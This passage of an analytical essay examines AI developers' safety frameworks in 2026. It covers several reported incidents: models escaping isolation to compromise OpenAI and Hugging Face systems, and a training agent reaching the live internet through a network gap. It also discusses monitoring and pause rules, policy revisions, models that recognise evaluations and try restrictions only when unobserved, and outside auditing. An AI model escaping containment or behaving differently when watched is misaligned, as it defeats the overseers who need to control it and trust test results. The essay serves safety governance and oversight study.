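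Anthropic later revised its assessment, at least by publishing an analysis that classed the behaviour as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. That fits poorly with its argument in August, reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's first pause

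OpenAI's most serious incident also began with a cybersecurity test. In July its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Monitoring would probably have been the best chance of catching the Hugging Face breach early, but OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, such as its main training runs and the models its staff used. Any system that matches safeguards to an estimate of danger has this weakness, because if the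 estimate is too low, the company also leaves out the monitoring that would have shown the mistake.

OpenAI's staff began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, the day after one of the affected internal services became unstable and stopped. The risk assessment had covered hacking in general but did not predict or detect this event.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models above a certain capability. This monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If staff could not establish within 30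 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to stop the activity.

Another case that summer had a better outcome. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time. A small, supervised trial by staff revealed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The live pilot in Amsterdam had also caught a risk in this way.

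### The September halt

On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training to search for information found a gap in the company's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run, then also halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI already had a safety case for this work. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), by the news agency IANS, the company said the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second held.

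The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed account on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If contact with the internet counted as a top-priority alert, as it presumably did, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner under the rule announced in August.

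This was a clear improvement on July. OpenAI had identified the risk in advance, caught it quickly and could say exactly which part of its argument had failed. A checklist would have been less useful, because the network restrictions existed and someone could truthfully have ticked the box for them.

On 28 September OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

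| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | Training in safe behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Training in safe behaviour, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

The second stage deserves as much attention as the third, because once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can access the internet, OpenAI's source code and the company's internal messages. A framework that applied only before public release would not have covered this stage or the events of July and September.

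OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But in September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order, so it is more important that the system now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI has also begun to look for such gaps before an incident reveals them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own containment, and that they found new paths to the internet. An assessment that finds faults gives better grounds for confidence than one that finds none, provided the company repairs the faults.

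### Companies can rewrite their thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and many of the changes made it clearer or stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Other changes made the rules easier to meet. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its rules allowed six months. The company explained that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible. In May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand, a revision it called minor, and it put that standard into force for the first time the same month. Someone who read only that Anthropic met the standard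 would not have known that the company had just changed it.

Outsiders know about these changes because Anthropic keeps a public log of them. A fixed policy would have been poor, because nobody in 2023 could have specified good tests for the models of 2026. But the company can change the standard it has to meet, and may do so when a model is close to it. Anthropic admitted in February that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said such judgements were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

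A company could limit the problem by delaying when any looser rule takes effect. If a new threshold applied only to models whose training began after its publication, nobody could change it to suit a model already waiting for release.

### Models that recognise tests

A framework also depends on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Those models are now old, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

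In an invented example, a model tries to get around a restriction in 2% of its tasks, but it recognises 90% of tests and never tries in those it recognises. Evaluators who ran 1,000 tests would expect to see two attempts instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests would only give them a more precise estimate of the same misleading rate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite METR's conclusion that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough on its own.

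It is also dangerous for models to mistake real systems for a simulation, as Anthropic's models did in these incidents. They behaved more recklessly than they might have had they known the systems were real. A company may encourage this mistake by telling models they are in a test so that they will show everything they can do.

Tests based on real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Before staff can use a new model, OpenAI replays records of past programming tasks and measures how the model behaves. Companies also monitor models in use, where there is no test to recognise, and some detectors examine a model's internal activity as well as its output. But monitoring finds a problem only after it has begun, so it works best alongside restrictions on what the model can access.

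### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outsiders need access to private information to check a company's judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

Evaluators currently reach AAL-1 at best. At this level they mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible; at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

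They want auditors to examine internal use, security and decision-making as well as released products. The 2026 incidents support this proposal, since an auditor who tested only OpenAI's public models would have learned nothing about the unmonitored research model. They also propose that an audit's findings should lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. Under that rule, the findings of an audit that assumed OpenAI's training runs were isolated would have lapsed on 20 September.

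Anthropic and OpenAI widened outside access in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI set out its own in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, and others on lesser terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
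| Publication | No veto over METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can request delays |

On paper, the METR staff at Anthropic have much of what AAL-2 requires. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic grants METR access by agreement and could presumably end it. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem, but an agreed scope may exclude whatever goes wrong.

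Redactions are reasonable when the removed text would help someone steal a model or evade its safeguards. Readers can judge the remaining text better if the evaluator is allowed to say how much the company removed and whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion. Because companies release new models so often, a report that appears three months late may describe a model that most customers no longer use.

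METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also published their own reports on the Hugging Face breach, so the public does not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. These investigations came after the breach. Evaluators already inside a company have a chance to question a decision before it causes harm, such as the decision not to monitor a model that seemed too weak to be dangerous, but they can't stop the company from going ahead.

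Evaluators who depend on a company for access or income may be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat were. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from seeking out favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### Flexible or binding frameworks

The companies defend flexible frameworks partly from experience. Anthropic's early thresholds were less clear than it had expected, and a binding version would have tied the company to inconclusive tests. A company facing firm rules can also be tempted to define them so that they are easy to satisfy. If only the careful companies stop, the others will build the most powerful models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly argues that a laboratory holding back alone can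 fall behind.

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026 while its rivals continued, and it remained one of the leading companies. This weakens the argument about competition a little. But the pauses were short, and both followed an incident that had already embarrassed the company, so they do not show that a company would stop for a year because of a test result.

Critics answer that a promise is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Customers, staff and governments may have relied on the old policy when deciding how far to trust Anthropic, and they had no say in the change.

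On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree on little beyond the statement. The statement is evidence that people have lost trust in Anthropic, but it does not measure danger, and much of its criticism would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors.

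Both sides have reason to prefer a rule that binds every company. Such a rule would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone, and no company could rewrite it when its model came close to the limit. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require safety and security measures, strengthen public testing before release and support independent assessment. The leading companies have also signed a joint letter on pacing the development of advanced AI.

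OpenAI's latest proposal would require developers to prove that their safeguards work before they pass each agreed limit, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It does not specify the limits or how developers would pass the check. A law could begin with duties that do not depend on a disputed threshold. It could require companies to monitor every powerful model they train, including those they believe to be weak, to isolate hazardous tests from real systems, and to admit evaluators they cannot dismiss.
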